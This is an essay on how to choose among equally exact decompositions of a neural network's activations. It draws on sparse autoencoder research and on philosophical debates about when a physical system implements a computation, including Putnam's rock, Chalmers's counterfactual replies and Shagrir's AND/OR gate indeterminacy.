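# Which of many valid decompositions counts as the computation a network performs

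## Networks, features and decompositions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Training adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well. The result is something like a program with no comments, variable names or marked division into parts, so researchers have to divide it themselves. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work as breaking the network into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, then testing the guess.

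Two researchers can break the same layer of a network into different lists of parts and each reconstruct the layer's output exactly. For example, one list might include "blue" and "square" as separate parts, while the other includes "blue square" as a single part. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about physical systems and the computations they carry out. For neural networks, whether one of the researchers is wrong depends on exactly what each is claiming, and stating those claims precisely requires some vocabulary.

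### Layers, activations and features

A network is a chain of layers. The simplest kind of layer, written $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$ in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds a second list $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the entries of $W$ and $b$, called the weights, which are fixed afterwards. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is the activation, and each entry is the output of one neuron. With $n$ neurons, every activation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called the activation space. A language model turns a text into a sequence of such points, layer after layer, and finally into a prediction of the next word or word fragment.

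Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts. They work well in some image networks, where one neuron responds to curves and another to dog snouts. In language models, a neuron more often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look at directions in activation space instead. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and if two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. A famous example comes from networks that turn single words into vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

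"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not commit to any. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat" and "car" qualify, but so does the mixture "cat + car", which hardly seems like one thing. If a feature is any property that people understand, the definition excludes properties that a protein-folding network represents but biologists have not yet discovered. Their working definition was a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, which they admitted is slightly circular. The "cat + car" objection is a small version of the two researchers' problem, because most people would call "cat" a part and "cat + car" a mixture, yet as vectors they are the same kind of object.

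The word "feature" is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. It helps to call the property of the input a "feature" and a direction proposed as its vehicle an "atom".

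A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, and language models seem to represent far more than $n$ things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network gets around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, whose number can grow exponentially with $n$. Features represented this way interfere with each other. Levine's example puts five features in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, and measuring along either direction gives 1 + cos 72°, about 1.31, instead of the correct value of 1. An error of that size does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

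In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the neurons can't be a complete list of its parts. An activation also no longer determines the strength of each feature. When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, an activation has only two coordinates, so infinitely many combinations of the five feature strengths produce the same activation. Choosing one of them requires a further assumption.

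### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually assume sparsity. When the feature directions are known, finding their strengths in a given activation is a classical problem with a good theory. But a network does not come with a list of its feature directions, so researchers have to infer the directions and strengths together from a large sample of activations. This is called dictionary learning. The dictionary is the set of directions, each direction is an atom, and the code for an activation records which atoms are active and how strongly.

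A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns a dictionary for one layer of a large one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $n$ entries, into a code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Most entries of the code are zero. The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. The decoder multiplies each atom by its strength in the code, adds up the results along with a constant offset, and so arrives at $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Training then pushes down the quantity

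$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

sometimes with an extra term for housekeeping. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, often just the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE will trade for a sparser code. A popular alternative, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each code. Either way, the recipe depends only on the activations at this layer. What the rest of the network does with them never enters.

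Researchers had conjectured that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues later called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

A transcoder is built like an SAE but reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it stands in for a piece of the network's computation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network's computational graph that is responsible for the network's behaviour on some task. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) builds circuits out of a transcoder's atoms.

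### One activation, two exact codes

The puzzle of the two researchers can arise in a layer with only two neurons. On one input, both neurons output 1, so the activation is (1,1).

With the dictionary {(1,0), (0,1)}, the vector (1,1) is exactly the sum of both atoms, each active at strength 1. If we add a third unit-length atom along the diagonal, (1,1)/√2 or about (0.71, 0.71), that atom alone can reconstruct the vector with a coefficient of √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so we can't use reconstruction error to distinguish the codes.

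Once the diagonal atom is available, there are infinitely many exact codes. If each of the two original atoms has strength $t$ and the diagonal atom has strength $\sqrt{2}(1-t)$, the total is (1,1) for every $t$ between 0 and 1. The strengths sum to $\sqrt{2} + (2-\sqrt{2})t$, which is smallest at $t=0$, where only the diagonal atom is active. This code also has the fewest active atoms, one instead of two or more. Sparsity therefore selects a single code, but this doesn't establish whether that code corresponds to anything the network does.

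Leask and colleagues describe a case like this, in which each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active atoms to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine atoms, one per combination, needs only one. Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, had warned that sparsity training might lead to atoms for common combinations for this sort of reason. Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, explain that one atom for a pair of features that occur together incurs a smaller penalty than two active atoms.

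The combinations are sparser even when both dictionaries are the same size. *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) gives a version with two colours and two shapes, where each dictionary has four atoms, instead of nine for the combinations and six for the separate properties. If the later layers of the network use colour and shape independently, then "blue" and "square" are the parts that matter to the computation, and an SAE trained on this layer will tend to miss them. Further analysis of the same activations will not help, because the missing information is in how later layers use them. Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish "features of the activations", which account for the statistical pattern in a layer, from "features of the model", which the network's own computations use.

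### When two accounts really disagree

Many differences between decompositions are harmless relabellings. Two dictionaries may list the same atoms in a different order, or one may have an atom twice as long and halve its strengths. Nelson and colleagues ignore such differences when they define reproducibility for SAEs, which requires independent training runs to produce nearly the same atoms and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The coordinates of activation space can be just as arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow. This could change every number in the word vectors without changing what the model computes.

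Decompositions can also differ in their level of detail. Williams and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience, where one explanation treats the firing of a neuron as a single event and another describes the ion channels that open and close to produce it. Both can be true, since the finer account describes what happens inside one step of the coarser one. Similarly, one dictionary can have a single atom for mathematical text while a larger one has separate atoms for several kinds of mathematics, a pattern known as feature splitting.

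Two accounts of a network are true rivals if they are at the same level of detail but posit different parts or steps, and no relabelling turns one into the other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a task in which the network receives a list of $n$ numbers and must decide whether it is a rearrangement of 1 to $n$. For $n=3$, the list [3,1,2] passes and [1,2,2] fails. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3. Another is to look for duplicates, which works if only those three numbers can appear, because a list of three with no repeats must then contain each of them once. The two methods always give the same answer, though their steps have little in common.

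Whether two interpretations of a network compete depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for this task, four that sort and two that count, and the sorting ones differ in details such as whether they sort upwards or downwards. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards are rival accounts if the question is how the network sorts, but not if it is only whether the network sorts. Sun and Toneva therefore tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, and call two interpretations equivalent when any network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that a definition with no fixed level leads to pathological results.

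Describing the activation as "blue" and "square" is compatible with describing it as "blue square". Anyone can translate one description into the other, and both are true. They become rivals when the researchers add that these are the units the network works with, because the two claims then lead to different expectations. Subtracting the "blue" atom (1,0) from (1,1) leaves (0,1), a square without a colour, whereas subtracting the diagonal atom at its full strength leaves (0,0), with neither colour nor shape.

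### Faithful to what?

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the network, and the word covers at least three different kinds of match.

The weakest standard concerns only outputs. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* (2026), part of a series on choosing between circuits, defines a circuit as observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full network on each of them. The sorting and counting procedures are faithful to each other in this sense. A more demanding standard requires the explanation to reproduce the network's internal activations as well, and reconstruction error measures how closely it does so. The third standard requires the explanation to match the causal steps that lead from one activation to the next. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this mechanistic faithfulness and asks whether a transcoder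 that replaces a layer works by the same mechanism as the layer.

An exact match to a layer's activations guarantees a match in outputs, because the later layers receive the same numbers, but a match in outputs does not guarantee a match in activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten neurons that together approximate the function $x^2$, where the next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten. An explanation could get the other nine directions entirely wrong and still predict every output. Even a perfect match to activations does not determine the causal steps, as the earlier example of the activation (1,1) shows.

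Olah thinks researchers were slow to notice how much changed in the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with awkward atoms still gives a usable description of what the activations contain, but a transcoder can have readable atoms and small errors on familiar inputs while using a mechanism that the layer does not use. There is some protection against this because a transcoder replaces only one step and has to produce the right activations at the end of it. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have identical memory contents after every operation, at which point they are probably the same algorithm. The protection presumably weakens as each replacement covers more of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes the danger that transcoders spanning several layers will replace a chain of dependent steps with a sum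 of one-step shortcuts that has the same behaviour.

Olah also distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. The same mechanism can be described simply or clumsily, and the main drawback of a clumsy description is that it takes longer to understand. An unfaithful description can leave the reader with a false belief about the network.

### Why anyone needs to choose

The choice of decomposition may hardly matter for inputs like those a network has already seen, since the rival accounts agree on them by construction. On new inputs, the accounts can disagree. In the list task with $n=3$, suppose the network is given [1,2,4], although it has never seen a 4 before. A network that sorts and compares should answer no, while one that looks for duplicates finds none and should answer yes. Levine makes the general point that several algorithms can fit the training data equally well, training produces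 one of them, and predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which.

Much of the interest in AI safety comes from cases like that. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. These goals do not all require the same knowledge of the network. Either dictionary is enough to detect a blue square, but removing "blue" while leaving "square" alone requires knowing how the later layers use them.

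Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single right decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving networks "at their joints", which suggests that the divisions exist before anyone looks for them. Williams and colleagues reject this view and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. A decomposition can still fail by that standard. If the later layers use colour and shape separately, a researcher who deletes the "blue square" atom to remove the colour will also remove the shape.

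## When a physical system carries out a computation

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to carry out, or "implement", a particular computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published a proof that, on the most obvious definition of implementation, an ordinary rock implements every computation of a certain simple type. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, but they disagree about what is wrong with the definition, or whether anything is. Several of their proposals resemble the criteria that researchers now apply to decompositions of networks.

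### The simple mapping account

The computations in Putnam's proof are finite-state automata. Such an automaton consists of a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. A simple example has two states, A and B, that always alternate. It takes no input, so if it starts in A, it can only run ABABAB and so on.

For a physical object to implement this automaton, it seems the object should have states that correspond to A and B and change in the same pattern. This is the simple mapping account, which Curtis-Trudel states in two steps in *Computation in Context*. We group the system's detailed physical states into types and choose a function $f$ that pairs each type with a state of the computation. The system implements the computation if, whenever it is in a state of type $p_1$ and the computation's rules lead from $f(p_1)$ to $m_2$, the system goes into a state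 of some type $p_2$ with $f(p_2) = m_2$.

The account works well for ordinary computers. An engineer groups voltages near 0 into one type and voltages near 3 into another, labels them 0 and 1, and finds that the chip's changes follow its logical design. The account also covers Turing machines and programs as easily as automata. Its problem is that it puts no limit on which physical states we may group together.

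### Putnam's rock

Putnam's proof is in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the main steps and then criticizes them.

Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. A complete state specifies every physical detail of the rock. Let $s_1$ be the set of complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same complete state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. The seven sets therefore do not overlap.

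We can define a physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and a physical state $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", then pair $a$ with A and $b$ with B. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *abababa* while the automaton goes through ABABABA, so the rock implements the automaton on the simple mapping account.

Nothing about the rock favours this automaton over others. To get one that cycles through three states, A, B and C, we group $s_1$, $s_4$ and $s_7$ as A, $s_2$ and $s_5$ as B, and $s_3$ and $s_6$ as C. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and any object that does not repeat its states.

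John Searle drew a broader conclusion with less proof. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program (quoted in Shagrir, *The Nature of Physical Computation*). He added that a big enough wall would implement every program. Jack Copeland later supplied a proof for machines whose memory registers may occupy different parts of the object at different times. Shagrir credits an early version of the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if we group its states suitably. Putnam works with states of the whole rock, whereas Searle and Copeland match pieces of the program to pieces of the wall.

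Curtis-Trudel gives a more general derivation, which assumes only that we can divide the object's states into as many types as the computation has states. Pair them one to one with a function $f$. If $T_M$ is the computation's next-state function, define a next-state function $T_P$ on the physical types by

$$T_P(s_1) = s_2 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad T_M(f(s_1)) = f(s_2).$$

The two structures then match by construction. I think it would be easy to read too much into this step.

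The definition supplies a next-state function, but the simple mapping account concerns the rock's actual state changes, and nothing so far guarantees that those changes follow $T_P$. Putnam ensures that they do by grouping the states in the order they occur.

### What follows if the rock computes

Arguments like Putnam's are called triviality arguments because they threaten to make claims about computation true of everything and therefore uninformative. Putnam's target was the theory that the mind is a computation. The computational sufficiency thesis holds that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. If this thesis is true and a rock implements every automaton, then the rock has a mind. Shagrir adds in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a human brain would have every possible mind at once.

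The claim that every object implements every algorithm would also undermine explanations in ordinary computer science. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to $n^2$ to sort $n$ numbers, and an engineer explains this by saying that it uses selection sort, which repeatedly searches the remaining numbers for the smallest. Mergesort would have taken time proportional to only $n \log n$. As Curtis-Trudel points out, the explanation depends on the laptop not using mergesort as well. If the claim were true, the laptop would also be using mergesort, and the explanation would fail.

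Most replies grant that Putnam's mapping exists and deny that a mapping is enough.

### What the rock would have done

Putnam's mapping covers a single stretch of seven minutes. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into states that belong to none of the seven sets. Chalmers argues that a system implements the computation only if it would go from $a$ to $b$ however it came to be in $a$, not just on the one occasion observed.

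Putnam tried to show that a rock's state $a$ in one minute causes its state $b$ in the next. He imagined an observer who can predict $b$ from $a$ because they know all the laws of nature and every outside influence on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replies that $a$ has to fix $b$ without the information about outside influences.

The mapping also leaves out any state the automaton has but did not enter. Suppose the table for A and B also has the rules that D follows C and C follows D. A run that starts at A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's recipe pairs nothing with them. Chalmers concludes that the rock matches one trace of the automaton (the states it goes through on one run), not the automaton itself.

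It turns out to be easy to repair both faults. Give the rock a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a dial, and suggests marks on a rock as an example. Each combination of a clock state and a dial position then gets a state of the automaton:

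| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial 2 | C | D | C | D |

Wherever the system starts in this table, it moves one column to the right and arrives at the correct next state. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D, and this is true even if nobody ever turns the dial. With enough dial positions and a clock that never repeats a state, the construction works for every automaton without inputs. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore meets the counterfactual requirement, although Putnam's original rock does not.

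Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only pass through a fixed sequence of states and then loop, so a clock has enough structure to implement it. Inputs allow branching, because the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input.

Even then, a version of the problem remains. One machine might output zero whatever its input, while another tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. They behave identically, but only the second seems to be testing for primes. The simple machine can be given a dial and an input memory that records every input so far. Each possible record can then be mapped to the state that the prime-testing automaton would reach after those inputs. Because no two input histories share a record, this mapping is consistent and satisfies every counterfactual. By this definition,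 the simple machine now tests for primes, although all the testing was done in constructing the mapping.

The same construction applies to the earlier task of checking whether a list is a rearrangement of 1 to $n$. If we write the sorting method and the duplicate-finding method as automata with the same inputs and outputs, any system that gives the right answers and has a dial and an input memory implements both. A recent theorem about neural networks relies on a similar freedom in choosing the mapping.

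One might object that the input memory has no effect on what the machine does. Chalmers considers requiring each state to be causally relevant to the output, but is unsure this would work. The calculation in a genuine prime-tester that always outputs zero has no effect on the output either.

### States with parts

Chalmers prefers to change the type of automaton. So far, each state has been a single item with no internal structure. For the coloured shapes from the previous section, an automaton could have nine unstructured states, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, or it could have a colour component and a shape component with three values each. Both can follow the same rules, but when we use components, we also claim that something in the system holds the colour and something else holds the shape.

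A combinatorial state automaton is an automaton whose states have components. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component. It must also make the right transition from every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur in practice.

The input-memory trick is much harder to apply here. Suppose an automaton has three components, and three regions of a system keep records $a$, $b$ and $c$. If each region adds only the latest input $I$ to its own record, the system goes from $[a,b,c]$ to $[aI,bI,cI]$. The new record in the first region depends only on $a$ and $I$, but the next state of the automaton's first component usually depends on the other components too. The mapping therefore fails when we combine a record from one history with records from another.

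To avoid this, each region would have to copy all three records, so that the next state is $[abcI,abcI,abcI]$. The system then roughly triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size, and Chalmers notes that it would soon outgrow the known universe. His definition still allows such systems in principle, which he regards as a defect. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

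He also doubts the requirement of distinct regions. Without it, any system that implements the nine-state automaton would automatically implement the one with colour and shape components, so the components would add nothing. But the requirement excludes ordinary computers that move a stored value around in memory. It also causes difficulty for neural networks. Each neuron can count as a region, but features in superposition share neurons, so most of the decompositions that interest researchers would fail the test as Chalmers wrote it. A weaker condition might be that one can change the colour without changing the shape, and that the later layers respond accordingly.

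Some philosophers reject the appeal to counterfactuals altogether. Chalmers describes an argument by Tim Maudlin about blocking a connection in an idle part of a system. This changes what the system would have done, and so perhaps which computation it implements, but not what actually happens in it. Maudlin found it implausible that this could remove the system's conscious experience. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also disagrees with Chalmers. These objections have some force against a theory of consciousness but much less in interpretability, where one reason to want an account of a network is to know what it would do on inputs it has not yet received.

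### Limits on the grouping

A more direct reply to Putnam is that "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" is not a proper physical state, because its members have nothing in common except that someone listed them together. Shagrir reports a related criticism by Matthias Scheutz, who argues that counterfactual requirements are not enough if physical states can be grouped without restriction.

Peter Godfrey-Smith is associated with the proposal that the grouping should be natural, so that states of the same type resemble each other physically. According to Godfrey-Smith in *Online Papers*, the conclusion of triviality arguments is that a functional description either applies to any complex system or amounts to a description of behaviour. He thinks functionalists can resist this conclusion, but requiring physical similarity conflicts with their hope of describing what a system does regardless of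 what it is made of. Chalmers does not pursue the proposal because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states.

For networks, one candidate for such a line is to count only directions in activation space as features, as some researchers already do. This excludes most possible groupings, including many contrived mappings, but it does not decide between separate "blue" and "square" features and a single "blue square" feature, since all three are directions.

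Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account restricts the kind of system as well as the grouping. *Computational implementation* (Ritchie and Piccinini, 2018) starts from the apparent fact that digital computers compute and rocks do not. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism, a set of organised parts, whose function is to process certain physical states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between those states, such as high and low voltage, and not on what they are made of. A rock has no such function, so it does not compute, whatever mapping we construct. The account seems better suited to separating computers from rocks than to choosing between two decompositions of a network that everyone agrees is computing something. Other philosophers require that the states represent something, which matters most when one device fits two computations.

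### Keeping the simple account

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, thinks the search for a stricter definition is a mistake. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever computation the brain does, and sees no harm in this, since electrical engineers design working chips without worrying about Putnam's proof. It is a problem only for someone who also holds the computational sufficiency thesis, that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind, and Schweizer would drop that thesis. Geologists have no comparable rule for when a collection of particles is a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds.

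Each scientific project, rather than the definition, then sets the restrictions on the mapping. A mapping that explains a vending machine must pair the automaton's inputs with real coins and its outputs with real cans, and the automaton's internal states must follow the causal chain the engineers built. A mapping that explains a brain must use states that neuroscience recognises, and it must predict both the next brain state and the person's behaviour. A bucket of water produces no intelligent behaviour, so a computational theory of it would have nothing to explain.

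Schweizer sets a stricter standard for computational explanation than many of the people he criticises. Neuroscientists explain part of the control of eye movements by saying that the brain integrates eye velocity to obtain eye position. Schweizer objects that this identifies a mathematical function from inputs to outputs but gives no procedure for computing the integral. He would not call the explanation computational until someone specifies the intermediate steps and matches them to brain states. Similarly, a researcher who knows only that a network checks lists correctly would still have to specify the steps it uses and match them to its internal states.

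Schweizer's requirements for a good explanation look a lot like Piccinini's requirements for a genuine computation. They disagree partly about whether these requirements determine what counts as a computation or only which computational explanations are good. So for Schweizer, a contrived mapping is useless but not false, and several mappings may be useful, since he sees no reason why a project's needs should leave exactly one. Chalmers also allows one system to implement several automata, as when a computer runs two programs at once, but he treats each implementation as an objective fact about the system.

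Curtis-Trudel also keeps the simple mapping account but makes implementation relative to a labelling scheme, which is a choice of how to group the physical states and what to call the groups. He borrows a comparison from Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because there is a right answer once we say what we are counting. Likewise, once we fix a labelling scheme, experiments can show whether a system implements a given computation.

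Curtis-Trudel even holds that Putnam's labelling supports predictions, since a rock in state B will next be in state A. But this prediction tells us little, because we need to know which physical states the rock goes through before we can write down the labelling. An engineer, by contrast, can specify the voltages that count as 0 and 1 before switching the chip on. Curtis-Trudel does allow for this difference when he discusses a robot that navigates an obstacle course. We can find a labelling to fit any path the robot has already taken, but some labellings also predict its path in new situations, and he counts this in their favour.

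According to Curtis-Trudel, whether a labelling scheme is suitable depends on what researchers already know about the system, the techniques they have and what they are trying to achieve. He therefore treats causal and semantic requirements as tools for different purposes, whereas most other writers treat them as competing definitions. A causal scheme can explain why one chip needs fewer operations than another, while a scheme based on what the states represent may suit a different question about the same chips. He takes no position on whether any of these schemes matches divisions that exist in nature. If several fit the evidence equally well, he would let researchers choose one that is familiar or easy to work with, and abandon it if later experiments count against it.

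## One device, two computations

Putnam could match his rock to any automaton because he grouped its states after seeing the order they came in. If we forbid that kind of grouping, the rock no longer computes, but some devices still fit more than one computation, which philosophers call computational indeterminacy. For these devices, all the groupings are physically natural, and the devices would make the right transitions whatever inputs arrived. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir claims only that some systems implement several computations, which could be true even if no system implements all of them. Chalmers's objections to Putnam don't apply to that claim.

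### AND or OR

The simplest case is a gate with two input wires and one output wire, the main example in *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021). Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
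| low, low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low, high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high, low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high, high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high means true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If low means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. Engineers usually write high voltages as 1 and low ones as 0, but the gate would work the same if they did the opposite.

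AND and OR are called duals because swapping true and false throughout the table of one gives the table of the other. NOT has no such partner because the swap leaves its table unchanged. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Fresco and colleagues calculate that the swap leaves a proportion $2^{2^{n-1}}/2^{2^n}$ of the true-or-false functions of $n$ inputs unchanged, which is 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs but only 1 in 65,536 of those with five.

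The same thing happens with numbers. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe a device that adds, so that 1 and 2 give 3. If we read each number $x$ as standing for $2^x$, the inputs are 2 and 4, the output is 8, and the device multiplies. Slide rules work this way. Moving the slide adds two lengths, and the spacing of the marks lets the user read the result as a product.

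### Three voltage levels

Shagrir's device has two gates, A and B, which receive the same pair of inputs. Both gates distinguish three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Gate A gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. Gate B gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise.

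To describe the device in 0s and 1s, we have to group the middle range with either the low one or the high one.

| Inputs, in either order | Outputs of A and B | Outputs if middle counts as 0 | Outputs if middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| low, middle | middle, middle | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| low, high | middle, high | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| middle, middle | middle, middle | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
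| middle, high | middle, high | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| high, high | high, middle | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the middle range counts as 0, A is an AND gate and B is an exclusive OR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together, their outputs form a binary number that is the sum of the inputs, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. If the middle range counts as 1, both gates are ordinary OR gates and the device no longer adds.

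Swapping 0 and 1 can't turn one of these descriptions into the other, because exclusive OR and OR are not duals. Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy. With the AND/OR gate, everyone agrees which voltages belong together, and only the groups' labels are undecided. With the three-level device, the grouping itself is undecided. Putnam's rock is the extreme case, where nothing restricts the grouping.

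Swapping true and false resembles reversing the signs of both an atom and its strengths in a network. The labels change to match, so "hot" becomes "cold" and an AND may become an OR, but the parts are the same. Moving the middle range is more like choosing between separate "blue" and "square" atoms and a single "blue square" atom, so the two descriptions are rival accounts. The comparison isn't perfect, because each grouping of the voltages discards information. Once the middle range counts as 0, nobody can recover whether a wire was at the low or the middle level. Both dictionaries keep the colour and the shape, so we can't reject either for leaving something out.

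### Letting content decide

Shagrir thinks that what a device's states represent determines which computation it performs, and he argues from how scientists classify such systems. Suppose part of Mary's visual system computes depth from the difference between the images in her two eyes, and Paul's does the same. One of Mary's neurons happens to respond to three levels, so her visual system also implements a second structure that Paul's lacks. A vision scientist would still say that they compute depth in the same way. If scientists classified visual systems by every structure they implement, small physical differences like this might prevent any theory of vision from covering more than one person.

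So Shagrir argues that only the structure behind the task counts, and that the neurons can't determine which structure that is, because they support both. He goes through other candidates and is left with the conscious experiences that accompany the states and the things in the environment that the states correlate with. Philosophers normally associate these with content.

Only the formal side of content matters to him. If a neuron fires at 0 to 5 millivolts for green objects and 5 to 10 for red ones, the right place to divide its activity is 5 millivolts. If we replace green and red with round and rectangular, the computation stays the same. It changes only if the boundary between the two classes of objects falls at a different voltage.

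Mark Sprevak made a similar argument about the AND/OR gate in 2010, saying that we can't tell which function it computes until we know whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0. Dewhurst sets out this argument in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016) before disputing it.

In a more recent example, from *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a robot arm connected to such a gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. In one robot, each high input signals pressure on one side of the gripping surface, left or right, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In another, each low input signals pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. OR explains the first robot's movement and AND explains the second's, although both robots contain the same gate. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

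Frances Egan, whose book he was discussing, answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts outside the gate are ordinary causal facts about which voltages arrive and what they do. She seems to be right about the arm, since anyone with the wiring diagram could predict its movements without knowing what the voltages stand for. Shagrir's best response is that we can extend the indeterminacy to the whole robot, which leaves no outside wiring to appeal to. But the part of a network we want to describe usually feeds into later layers, which play the role of the arm, and researchers can inspect their weights.

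### Going by the voltages alone

Dewhurst agrees that we can't tell AND from OR without content, but he denies that a computation has to be one or the other. A gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts differs physically from one that does so when either input is. We can tell the two apart by their voltages when they are in the same machine, and he thinks this is enough to say which computation each performs. For Shagrir's device, the correct description is the full three-level table, and the versions with 0s and 1s reflect how we choose to use the device.

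The drawback of this approach is that very few things compute the same function. An adder with three voltage levels does not perform the same computation as an adder with two. Fresco and colleagues add that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, and so would two electrical gates that run at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that his argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and is unsure how best to respond. One option he mentions is to let the relevant experts decide which physical differences count. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) also objects that this approach might undermine computational equivalence.

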